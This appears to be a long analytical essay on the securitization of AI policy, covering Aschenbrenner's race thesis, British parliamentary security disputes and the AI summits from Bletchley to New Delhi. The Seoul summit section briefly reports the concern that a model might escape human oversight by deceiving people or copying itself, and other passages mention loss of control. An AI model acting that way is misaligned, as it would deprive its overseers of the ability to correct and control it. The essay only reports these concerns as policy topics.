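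Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that when a government treats AI as a matter of national security, the effect on other countries depends on which threat it fears. Suppose the United States fears that terrorists will use AI to make a biological weapon, and therefore requires the safeguards on models and DNA orders that a cautious regulator would also want. Officials may be thinking only of Americans, but the safeguards would also help other countries, because a virus made anywhere could spread to all of them and a terrorist in Jakarta who used an American model would be hindered too. Other governments would gain from copying the policy, since none of them wants private groups to have such weapons.

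But if Washington and Beijing mainly fear each other, each has reason to put AI into its armed forces, spend more on the race and take less care. An agreement becomes harder to reach, and if one country seems close to a decisive system, the other may attack its data centres. Some measures serve this rivalry but also protect against other threats. If the United States makes companies guard their model weights so that China can't copy them, the same security also keeps out criminals and terrorists.

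Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the referent object, whether nation or humanity, matters less than how governments describe the threat and what they do about it. In their view, the choice between the two is less stark than Sears thought. They cite biological weapons, which states first gave up for national reasons and then banned by treaty.

Biological safeguards are an easy case, though, because they barely weaken a government's position against rival states. Loss of control over AI is a harder case. It is a danger shared by every country, but the most direct protection is to slow down the research that promises a military advantage. A government could sincerely fear an uncontrolled system and still refuse to slow down because it feared its rival more.

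### Whether declaring a race creates one

Critics who draw on Sears read *Situational Awareness* as a securitizing move on behalf of the United States. Aschenbrenner uses "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. He uses "existential" seven times, but three of those uses concern a race with China and only one clearly concerns the danger that AI itself poses to humankind. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also classify the work as national securitization, in which the "free world" needs protection and the United States represents it.

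Word counts understate Aschenbrenner's concern for humanity. He warns at some length that people could destroy themselves with weapons that superintelligence invents. But he treats an American lead as the main, and perhaps the only, way to prevent this, so in practice he puts the nation first.

Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as a prediction rather than a recommendation. He expects a government project whether or not it is a good idea. His critics reply that such a prediction can help bring about what it predicts. If American officials believe a race is inevitable, they will fund a project to win it. Chinese officials will notice and fund their own, and the Americans will take that as proof they were right. The critics add that Aschenbrenner dismisses a pause in a few words and presents the race as the only remaining choice.

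Critics also doubt that the United States would ever give up some of its lead to work on safety. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour when the United States was ahead. The Manhattan Project carried on after Allied investigators found, in late 1944, that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Officials who have spent years describing a deadly rival will find it hard to announce that they are far enough ahead to pause AI development for six months.

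This is a serious objection to Aschenbrenner's plan, though it overstates the role of governments in starting the race. Hendrycks and colleagues note that large corporations were already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". Those companies would compete for customers even if no official mentioned China.

The record since 2024 doesn't fully support either side. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) checked the predictions in May 2026 and found that most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on track, while the political ones had mostly failed so far. The companies hadn't merged, Congress hadn't approved trillions of dollars, and export controls had become looser. Aschenbrenner expected rapid progress in AI to lead to a government project, but it doesn't do so automatically. And if his essays were a securitizing move, they hadn't yet persuaded the people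 whose agreement a project would need. Dubach calls the political verdict provisional, since some of the deadlines fall in 2027 and 2028. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, which suggests that it can take more control without such a project.

### Security in China

The American argument relies heavily on what China is doing, and Chinese leaders have their own reasons for linking AI to security. In a 2021 study of the securitization of AI in China, the political scientist Jinghan Zeng argued that the central government uses security language to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Audiences are receptive because of old anxieties about technological backwardness, the Communist Party's concern with its own survival, and growing rivalry with the United States. Zeng also warned that securitization could undermine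 the government's aims for AI. A country that presents a technology as a source of national power gives foreign governments a reason to withhold chips and expertise.

China's 2017 national AI plan called AI a new focus of international competition and set a goal of leading the world by 2030. The plan and Zeng's study both came before *Situational Awareness*, so Aschenbrenner didn't introduce the idea of a contest. But the Chinese government was pursuing something broader than a race to superintelligence. Aschenbrenner wrote of what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party woke up to artificial general intelligence, which implies that it hadn't yet. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission described a Chinese strategy of self-sufficiency and dominance in industries that included batteries, aviation and robotics as well as AI.

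Chinese officials also worry about AI's possible effects at home. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require a security assessment for public chatbots that could influence opinion, and forbid them to produce content that undermines the state or the socialist system. This fits the link Guo and Zhang found between safety and "stability" in Chinese policy texts. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for self-reliance in the technology. Three months later his government proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. The government has therefore made security claims on behalf of the party, the nation and humanity, sometimes within the same year.

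Securitization also works differently where the public can't vote a government out. Chinese citizens have much less open debate to lose and less freedom to reject a security claim. The main effect in China may be on money and careers, as provincial officials and companies learn that projects with a security purpose get support. Their enthusiasm can show that the policy works, but it is poor evidence that anyone has freely accepted the security claim.

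### Lower standards in the name of security

A race may also weaken the country trying to win it. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that technologists are using the supposed race with China, along with speculation about existential risk, to put AI into military systems that would fail normal safety tests. Both work at the AI Now Institute, which often criticizes the AI industry.

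AI has been compared with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, developed early methods of risk analysis during a real arms race. He thought that experts should measure a risk and that society, through its institutions, should decide how much of it to accept. He regarded letting experts make that decision themselves as a mark of an autocratic society. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people already accept in daily life.

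Engineers turn a limit of this kind into a required failure rate. Under one common scale, a safety device at the strictest level, such as an emergency shut-off valve, may fail at most once in 10,000 times it is needed. At the lowest level, it may fail up to once in ten. Khlaaf and Myers West find nothing comparable in the safety frameworks of AI companies. The companies promise, for example, that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but they do not define the term or give a number. They also test general abilities, and a model that does well on puzzles may still be unfit to select military targets. An aviation regulator, by contrast, certifies a particular design for a particular use.

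The researchers think adversaries could exploit a military's reliance on commercial models. The military takes on the models' weaknesses, including training data and software that an enemy may have tampered with. The US Navy's chief information officer warned that such models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and advised against using them in operations. Corporate secrecy and military classification make it hard for outsiders to check the models for these weaknesses.

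Khlaaf and Myers West are more persuasive about the lack of limits than about its cause. AI companies had commercial reasons to avoid strict numerical limits, and might have avoided them even without any rivalry with China. The researchers also doubted that AI had achieved much in military use. That doubt has less force now that models are far more capable, although a model can become much better on average without anyone knowing how often it will fail in battle.

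Hendrycks and colleagues, who support the national security approach, describe the same pressure. They recount that in the 1940s the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than about a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of losing control above ten percent if the alternative were to fall behind. Voters would probably want a say in a risk that large, but they would be unlikely to hear about it in time.

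### The missing alternative

Supporters of the national approach often answer critics by asking what else would work. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that armed forces want some of the abilities, such as hacking, that a moratorium would treat as danger signs. Without a reliable way to verify compliance, each side would assume the other was cheating and continue development. People who accept much of the criticism of Aschenbrenner sometimes end up close to his position because they see little chance of a global agreement and think security officials may at least listen.

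There are proposed alternatives to treating AI as a matter of national security. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is one, and ordinary legislation could provide many of the protective measures that security writers want, such as better cybersecurity. But no one can tell from a draft agreement whether Washington and Beijing would sign it, and domestic laws can't restrain a foreign military.

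The national plans haven't passed this test either. Nobody has shown that a country can win a race to superintelligence and then stop safely, or that governments can threaten to sabotage each other's laboratories for years without a war. Aschenbrenner admits that he isn't confident a government project would be competent. His plan also ends in an international agreement, so it postpones the problem of trust until one side has a great advantage, roughly the position the United States was in when it offered the Baruch plan in 1946. The strategy of mutual sabotage requires each government to know what the other is building. A government that could watch a rival's training runs closely enough to sabotage them in time could probably also tell whether the rival was keeping a treaty.

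## The case that security claims intensify political contest

In August 2013 David Cameron, the British prime minister, wanted to join American air strikes on Syria after a chemical attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of civilians. His government published an intelligence assessment that blamed the Syrian regime. Most members of parliament would probably have deferred to such a document a generation earlier, but this time they argued over it for a day and defeated the government by 285 votes to 272, and Cameron gave up the plan.

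Many critics and supporters of security framing assume that an issue leaves politics once it becomes a matter of security. Other scholars think votes like this one show that this assumption is out of date. If they are right, telling people that AI could destroy a country or humanity may start more arguments about AI than it ends.

### Security as everyday political business

*The Politicisation of Security*, a special issue edited by Hagmann, Hegemann and Neal (2018), collects work of this kind, on subjects from Sweden's feminist foreign policy to the regulation of foreign terrorist fighters. Their introduction uses three ideas from research on European politics. Controversy is open disagreement about a policy. Mobilisation means that more people and organisations join the dispute. Arena shifting means moving a question from one institution to another, for example from an intelligence agency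 to a parliamentary committee or a court.

The editors call the consequences of politicization ambivalent and don't promise that it makes security policy better. It also doesn't happen everywhere. In her article in the issue, Pinar Bilgin finds a "sacralisation" of security in Turkey that defies politicization. Hegemann and Schneckener (2019) describe a mixed picture in the European Union, where security policies attract more public controversy and more competing demands than they used to, but EU institutions also use their role in security to build their own authority.

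Andrew Neal, one of the three editors, made the longest case for this view in *Security as Politics* (2019), a study of British politics since the 1980s. At the start of that period, Parliament had passed no law governing MI5, the domestic security service, and ministers did not officially admit that MI6, its foreign counterpart, existed. Neal interviewed politicians, including three former cabinet ministers, about the unwritten rules of that time. Members without government posts helped keep themselves out of security policy by deferring to ministers and assuming the subject wasn't theirs. Since then, parliamentary committees have taken up security far more often. They compete less over which party wins than over whether they can hold the government to account.

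Neal argues that securitization theory cannot describe this change because it defines security and normal politics as mutually exclusive. He separates how intensely people dispute an issue from which institution deals with it, whereas the theory combines them. He calls a change of institution "arena migration" because often nobody plans it. If a transport committee starts asking about cyberattacks on railways, rail security has entered ordinary politics even if few voters have noticed. Neal also finds that departments increasingly treat security as a matter of risk, which lets them rank it below other goals such as economic growth, and he concludes that more security means more politics.

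Parliamentary activity isn't strong enough evidence for this conclusion. Gad and Petersen (2011) recount in *Concepts of politics in securitization studies* that some scholars think governing elites are erasing the line between the exception and normal life. On that view, the committees may have changed security less than it has changed them. Sundaram (2021) complains in a *Review* of the book that Neal doesn't judge whether the change is good or bad. Mello and Peters (2018) note in *Parliaments in security policy* that researchers still know little about how parliamentary involvement affects what governments do.

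British bans on terrorist groups show how little a parliamentary debate can let members change. Both Houses of Parliament must debate and approve each order that adds groups to the list, but they may not amend it, as PRIO's *To ban or not to ban a terrorist organisation* explains. A member who thinks that only four of the five groups on an order deserve a ban has to accept or reject all five.

### How an alarm draws people in

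A 2008 dispute over detention better illustrates how a security claim can intensify political contest. Gordon Brown's government asked Parliament to let police hold terrorism suspects without charge for 42 days instead of 28. Ministers argued that plots had become so complex and deadly that investigators might run out of time.

That argument raised the stakes. A custody limit is normally a matter for criminal lawyers, but now one side was talking about mass murder and the other about locking up innocent people for six weeks. This drew in people who would have ignored a routine bill on police procedure. Human rights groups campaigned against the proposal, as did Eliza Manningham-Buller, who had run MI5 until the previous year and whom nobody could easily accuse of misunderstanding terrorism.

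Opponents then made a rival claim about what was in danger. David Davis, the Conservative spokesman on home affairs, said the state was destroying British liberties, and in June 2008 he resigned his seat to fight a by-election on the issue. Neal interprets the resignation through *parresia*, an ancient Greek practice of speaking freely at personal risk, which the philosopher Michel Foucault studied. Davis was also making a security argument, in which liberty needed protection and the government was the threat.

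Finally, ministers had to defend the measure in detail and explain why police needed more than 28 days when no case had yet required it. The Commons passed the proposal by nine votes, the House of Lords rejected it by 309 to 118, and the government dropped it.

None of these steps is automatic. Parliament had already raised the limit from seven days to 14 in 2003 and to 28 in 2006, so earlier security claims had largely succeeded. The 2008 proposal failed partly because Britain had an independent second chamber, an opposition willing to risk looking soft on terrorism, and a bill that anyone could read. If ministers had been able to change the limit by classified order, there would have been no public bill for Davis to oppose by resigning.

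### Extraordinary politics

Michael Williams has stressed securitization theory's debt to Carl Schmitt, but he also sees a more democratic possibility in it. He describes this in *Securitization as Political Theory*, his contribution to *What kind of theory*, a 2015 forum by Braspenning, Guzzini and colleagues. In ordinary politics, people bargain within rules they seldom question. A claim about survival can make them ask who ought to make the rules and what their community is for. Schmitt thought a sovereign answers such questions alone, whereas Williams treats extraordinary politics as a moment when a whole community may reopen its founding choices.

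The making of the American constitution fits this idea well, though it is not Williams's example. In 1787 many American politicians feared that their loose union of states would break up or come under the control of European powers. A convention called to revise the Articles of Confederation secretly drafted a new constitution instead. It also declared that nine states could approve the change, although the Articles required the consent of all thirteen. This was an extraordinary measure in the Copenhagen School's strict sense. But the constitution then went to elected state conventions, where people argued for months about representation, taxes, standing armies and slavery. Opponents lost the vote but won a promise of amendments, which became the Bill of Rights.

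The security scholar Claudia Aradau has argued that extraordinary politics necessarily speeds up decisions and turns some people into enemies. Roe's *Is securitization a 'negative' concept?* reopened the question of whether it must. The American case suggests that it need not, since ratification was slow and mostly public. But it also shows that extraordinary politics can exclude people. Enslaved people and almost all women had no vote on the new constitution, which protected slavery.

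People are already arguing over a founding choice of this kind when they debate whether anyone should build superintelligence and, if so, who would have the right to command it. Legislatures rarely face such questions when they regulate a product. But Williams describes only a possibility, and a frightened public may just as easily let a president make the choice.

### Outrage in Germany

A German case shows how much argument a government can survive. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that American and British agencies were collecting communications on an enormous scale. In *Outrage without Consequences*, Steiger, Schünemann and Dimmroth (2017) studied 287 documents that the German parliament, ministries and agencies produced over the next two years.

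This was clearly politicization by the standards of Hagmann, Hegemann and Neal. Chancellor Angela Merkel said that spying among friends was unacceptable, and the Bundestag set up a committee of inquiry. Germany and Brazil took the matter to the United Nations, where the General Assembly passed a resolution on privacy. The German government replaced Verizon, an American company that ran part of its communications network, with Deutsche Telekom.

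Intelligence cooperation with the United States hardly changed. Germany stopped sharing some information at one site in May 2015 and resumed in January 2016. In October 2016 the Bundestag passed a law that many experts said legalised extensive surveillance and might be unconstitutional. Journalists and campaign groups said it legalised activities that had been illegal. Steiger and colleagues attribute this outcome partly to how members of parliament had argued. Most favoured freedom but described it as something to balance against security, which suggested they would accept concessions. The government chose a forum whose resolutions are not binding.

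Hegemann and Kahl used the same debate to question the idea that governments have depoliticized security in every case. Both accounts can be right, since one is mainly about whether people argued and the other about whether anything changed.

The outrage did have consequences, but they took seven years. In May 2020, Germany's constitutional court upheld a complaint from journalists and the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders, finding the law's rules on surveillance abroad unconstitutional. The Bundestag had to rewrite them. The court still permitted bulk surveillance in principle, so the agencies kept much of what they wanted.

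The Snowden case supports critics of security framing in one respect. The dispute began with a leak, not with a government announcing a threat, and before then citizens could not contest the programmes because they did not know about them.

### Before and after acceptance

A follower of the Copenhagen School could accept most of this history and still keep the theory, which holds that argument over a securitizing move ends once the audience accepts it. Parliament refused Cameron's request in 2013 and the Lords refused the 42-day limit in 2008, so both moves failed, and neither dispute is evidence about politics after a successful move. Cameron also hadn't claimed that Britain's survival was at stake, so his request was at best a partial securitizing move.

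The disagreement is partly about what "politics" means. Gad and Petersen distinguish politics as an activity, in which people create meaning together, from politics as a sphere with its own institutions. An issue that leaves the sphere may still provoke much political activity. The founders' 1998 book allows for both, since it also calls securitization "a more extreme version of politicization", as Hansen points out. The two camps also want similar things. Juha Vuori wrote in Duck of Minerva's *Securitization Forum* that the theory is meant to bring issues labelled as security back into political debate.

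Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, distinguishes between making a complete security claim, the new status that an issue gains if the claim succeeds, and the consequences of that status. The new status changes people's rights and duties. It seems to follow that acceptance of the claim shifts the burden of persuasion from a government that says it needs an exceptional power to opponents who say it doesn't.

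Vuori argues that failed and dishonest claims also have effects. Listeners normally assume a speaker is sincere, but if they discover otherwise, they may assume insincerity the next time. This could help explain the vote on Syria. In 2003 the Commons had voted by 412 to 149 for a war over Iraqi weapons that turned out not to exist, and ten years later its members were much less willing to trust an intelligence assessment. A government or company that exaggerates a danger from AI may therefore find it harder to get people to listen when it warns of a real one.

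Acceptance is also a matter of degree. Vuori cites a scale by Karyotis and colleagues that runs from overwhelming failure, through precarious, conflicted and durable success, to overwhelming success. In a conflicted success, the government gets its measure adopted but faces active opposition.

The two views mostly describe different stages, but they conflict over whether contest ends with acceptance. The evidence goes against the strict Copenhagen view that it does. Parliament accepted 28 days' detention in 2006, people went on objecting, and in 2011 the government let the limit fall back to 14. Opponents of the Iraq war also went on objecting, and in 2016 an official inquiry largely agreed with them, but it was too late to undo the invasion. Later contest is more useful when a measure is easy to reverse. Officials can quickly withdraw a licensing rule for AI models, but they can't undo an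 attack on a rival's data centre, and they might not be able to recall a dangerous system built by a crash programme. Objections to measures that can't be reversed may matter only before those measures are accepted.

### Tests for AI

These cases suggest four ways to tell whether security claims have closed or intensified political contest over AI.

| Test | Signs of intensified contest | Signs of closed contest |
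|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | People outside the government and the AI companies gain a way to influence decisions | The same officials, executives and advisers decide while others comment |
| What counts as the threat | Groups with rival accounts of the danger get them into law or policy | Officials settle on one account and treat other harms as distractions |
| What legislators and courts do | They amend, delay, reject or strike down measures | They approve measures unchanged, or cannot see enough to judge them |
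| What happens under pressure | Governments withdraw or rewrite measures | Governments keep their measures whatever opponents do |

The first two tests are the easiest to pass and so the least informative. Muller (2025), in *Contesting the AI-Cybersecurity Nexus*, describes how British officials scrambled to respond to the release of ChatGPT, which some of them called a "Sputnik moment". Some emphasised AI safety, by which Muller means guarding against misuse, and others AI security, meaning the defence of systems against new threats. Muller warns that the government's reliance on technical experts and on companies such as OpenAI may narrow the debate. Specialists can disagree sharply over definitions while people outside their field have no say in the result.

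Policy changes made under pressure are better evidence, whether they tighten or relax security measures. In January 2020 the British government decided to let the Chinese company Huawei supply part of the country's 5G network. Dozens of Conservative MPs rebelled because they thought this was too dangerous. In July, after new American sanctions on Huawei, ministers ordered operators to remove its equipment by 2027. The rebels were contesting a decision even though they wanted more security, so anyone who counts only relaxed measures as signs of a healthy dispute will miss cases like this. The sanctions make it hard to say how much the rebels achieved. The same problem will arise with AI, since voters, companies and foreign governments all press for changes.

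Another difficulty is that people argue about AI for many reasons. Authors sue over copyright, and residents object to data centres because of noise or electricity prices. These disputes would probably have arisen even if nobody had mentioned extinction or China. A dispute supports the case that security claims intensify contest only if it involves the security claim itself, for example because opponents deny the threat, name a different one, or challenge a measure that the government justified by citing the threat.

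Public argument that changes no decisions would count against the case. If hearings and protests multiplied for years while officials kept the same thresholds, secret tests and contracts, AI would resemble German surveillance policy in 2016. The later court ruling is a reason not to draw that conclusion too early, but delay does more harm when a technology changes this fast. For example, a court that took seven years to rule on a measure from 2019, when OpenAI was worried about releasing GPT-2, would have ruled in 2026.

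## Did the AI summits make AI a security issue?

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 politicians, officials, executives, scientists and campaigners attended. Scientists and company heads had warned of extinction from AI that May, and the summit was governments' first joint response. If the warning securitized AI, the summit is the most likely place to find out who accepted it and what they agreed to do. Later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi had very different results.

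### The claim at Bletchley

Unlike the people who signed the extinction statement, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, could have asked Parliament for exceptional powers. A week before the summit, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he read out the statement and warned that humanity might lose control of AI completely, though he thought this very unlikely.

Sunak then told people not to lose sleep over it. He said that some experts thought it would never happen, and that his government's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet understand. He also published an assessment by the intelligence agencies, a step he called highly unusual. Hansen expects a government that makes a security claim to keep information from the public and ask for more freedom to act, but Sunak released information and asked for no new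 powers.

His referent object kept changing. In the October speech he promised to protect the British people and argued that only nation states had the power and legitimacy to do so. A week later, in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he said that the summit's achievements would "tip the balance in favour of humanity". He also had more than one audience. He wanted foreign governments and AI companies to take the danger seriously enough to cooperate, and voters to stay calm.

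The governments accepted a weaker version of the claim. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The words "existential" and "extinction" do not appear in the text, and the signatories promised research and "risk-based policies" that each country could adapt to its own laws.

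Readers disagreed about how much the governments had conceded. *On the UK Summit*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, complained that the declaration neglected existential risk. Castro's *Jumping on the Bletchley Declaration’s Existential AI Risk Bandwagon Hurts the US* complained that governments had made existential risk respectable, quoting the phrase about catastrophic harm as evidence.

### Measures without a broken rule

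On the second day a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and the leading Western AI companies met without China. They agreed to work together on testing new models, before and after release, for "critical national security, safety and societal risks" (UK government, *Safety Testing*, 2023). Britain had just founded an AI Safety Institute to do this work, and the United States announced one of its own. All the countries present also backed a scientific report on frontier AI led by Yoshua Bengio, which Sunak compared to the work of the UN's climate panel.

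None of these measures required anyone to break or suspend a rule. They were milder than ordinary regulation, since an AI company that changed its mind about testing was free to stop cooperating.

Participants did discuss stronger measures. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which collects summaries by the chairs of eight roundtables, records a suggestion that governments might restrict or even pause some frontier development. An enforced international pause could well have counted as an extraordinary measure. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists other ideas, such as presuming a model dangerous until its developer proves otherwise, testing models early in training, and turning voluntary commitments into law. Participants left all of these for later summits.

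The roundtable on loss of control gave a reason for waiting. Its chair reported that current systems were fairly easy to control because they needed human prompting and generally failed when asked to plan over time. That was a reasonable description of GPT-4, but not of the models of 2026, which can work for long periods with little supervision. A government that accepted the argument in 2023 would now need a different reason to wait.

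Sunak's speech, much like the statement he quoted, therefore described a threat to survival but proposed no exceptional measure for an audience to accept. At most, he made a weak securitizing move.

### The fight over the agenda

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day. He describes a polite but fundamental disagreement between three camps in *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, an essay for Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. The "doomers", a label he admits is disparaging, feared that people were about to build something cleverer than themselves and might not survive it. He calls Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, their most eloquent advocate. The optimists, including Yann LeCun and Nick Clegg of Meta, thought the dangers were fairly small.

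Martin counted himself among the "securo-pragmatists", who see AI as a set of useful technologies that create separate problems, both current and future. On this view, disinformation, lost jobs and autonomous weapons need largely different remedies, so there is no single thing called AI safety. Securo-pragmatists would require developers to build secure systems and hold them liable if they didn't.

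His main worry was that talk of extinction would draw effort away from everyday problems. For years, he recalls, governments had warned in good faith of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, while criminals and spies exploited ordinary software flaws every day. The comparison is a useful warning about how officials spend their time, but it holds only if the extreme dangers from AI also fail to appear. At least one danger on the Bletchley agenda has become real enough for a company to act on, since Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model because of its ability to hack.

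Critics outside the summit objected more strongly. More than 100 organisations and experts, including Amnesty International and trade union confederations representing tens of millions of workers, signed an open letter to Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) reproduces part of it. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" preoccupied with remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Meanwhile, they wrote, algorithms were already getting people fired and lenders were profiling people by postcode. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2023) accused the organisers of worrying about a future hundreds of years away.

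The post exaggerates, because several of the people giving the warnings expected human-level AI within a few years. The criticism that the summit left out present harms is also only partly right. The declaration covers bias, privacy and fairness, and one of the eight roundtables dealt with AI's effects on society. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* adds that the United Nations, the OECD and other bodies were already working on these wider issues, and that Bletchley complemented their work. The complaint about who took part is stronger, because company heads joined the second day's agreement on testing and no trade union did.

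Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, took up the critics' argument without rejecting the extinction warning. In a speech in London during the summit, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she called AI-made bioweapons a profound threat, then described an old man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. "Is that not existential for him?" she asked. She also described a woman threatened with faked sexual images and a father wrongly jailed because of biased facial recognition.

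Harris was making a rival security claim, with individuals and democracy as the referent objects. It had some success the same day, when the chair of the roundtable on society reported that AI posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". But the summit's official summary, published a day later, changed this to "an urgent threat". The British government was cautious about the critics' use of "existential", as the declaration had been about the doomers' use of it.

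### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU described extreme dangers more exactly than anyone had at Bletchley, so the language did not simply soften from one summit to the next. They named two kinds of "severe risks" in a statement included in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). A model might help terrorists or other private groups make chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Scientists from China and the West had proposed red lines against much the same things in Beijing two months earlier.

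The ministers also planned to work out when such risks became intolerable, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. On paper this was the strictest promise of the summit series, but it was voluntary, and each company would set its own thresholds.

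The Chinese government signed neither of the Seoul texts. Ten countries and the EU, the same group that had agreed on testing at Bletchley, issued the leaders' declaration and committed to protecting "democratic values". A statement on behalf of humanity is much weaker without China, and a group defined partly by its political values is more like the alliances that usually handle national security.

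The statement from the Paris summit in February 2025 had a wider group of signatories than the earlier ones, but it barely mentioned the dangers of AI. The list of signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) includes 58 countries, among them China and India. They wrote about access to AI, energy use, jobs, open models and the power of a few large firms. On safety, they praised the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments that companies had made there. They did not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control. They also left out the thresholds that ministers had hoped to bring to Paris, although several companies had published their own by then.

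The excluded groups had demanded many of the subjects in the Paris statement in 2023. A follower of Wæver could welcome this as desecuritization, since governments can bargain over jobs and energy in a way that they can't over survival. But the treatment of extreme risks looks more like the neglect that Floyd found in American environmental policy. The signatories left these risks out without moving them to an ordinary regulator or arguing that they were exaggerated.

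The United States and Britain refused to sign, "apparently for contrary reasons", according to Law Gazette. J. D. Vance, Harris's successor, dismissed the danger to humanity, telling the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety (Deepa Shivaram, *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's*, NPR, 2025). But in the same speech he described a danger to the nation, accusing "hostile foreign adversaries" of using AI to censor, spy and steal, and promising that his government would block them (transcript in Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*).

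Britain objected that the statement did too little about security. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote that it lacked clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that he found it hard to see what in the text the government disagreed with. His puzzlement is understandable, because the government objected to what the text left out. The omission was partly deliberate. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) records that the Paris statement, like the summits before it, covered only civil uses of AI, which left armies and intelligence services outside the series from the beginning.

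India called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit and made development and wider access to AI its main themes. The closing declaration included a call for secure and trustworthy AI. The United States and China both endorsed it, which was easier because its measures were voluntary.

Switzerland will hold the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, with the UN's telecommunications agency as a partner. The theme is trustworthy, inclusive and human-centred AI, according to ANI's *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026). The Swiss have budgeted almost six million francs and put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). In Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026), the minister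 Albert Rösti asks for the broad participation that campaigners found lacking at Bletchley. Some Swiss politicians want more urgency. Gerhard Andrey, a member of parliament, writes in *Parldigi direkt* (2026) that this is a critical moment in human history and that Geneva must produce more than a group photo.

### From safety to security

Three days after the Paris summit ended, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of defence ministers, generals and diplomats. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". It would also work with the defence ministry's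 scientists and set up a team with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

On the day Parliament returned from recess, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee to explain the name, and ministers put a statement before both Houses, *AI Security Institute* (2025). None of this needed a vote, because the institute was part of Kyle's department.

In June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives it the job of comparing American AI with that of adversaries, looking for hidden "backdoors" in foreign systems and securing "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". Lutnick also claimed that earlier officials had used national security as a "guise" for censorship and regulation, yet he gave the centre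 a more openly national purpose than they had.

Both governments may seem to have replaced humanity with the state as the thing in need of protection, and critics of the British change saw it roughly that way. Experts quoted in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* described a pivot from safety to national security, and the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) described a turn towards using frontier AI in defence.

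However, national security was already a concern before the renaming. The 2023 agreement on testing put it first in a list of risks. The head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sat on the advisory board of the taskforce that became the British institute. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, said at the renaming that its focus had been on security from the start, and Kyle insisted that its work "won't change".

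Kyle's assurance is hard to reconcile with Sunak's promise in October 2023 that the institute would examine every risk, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. By 2025 the government had dropped bias but kept the extreme risks. So the British change weakened the focus on threats to humanity less than the focus on harms to individuals, such as the man in Harris's speech who loses his health cover because of an algorithm. The government still gave weight to harm to individuals if a criminal caused it, but much less if a company or a welfare office did.

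The institute's later work supports this view. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control, with Canada's AI safety institute among its partners. A body concerned only with Britain's enemies would be unlikely to prioritize this research, because loss of control would threaten everyone and other countries can use the results.

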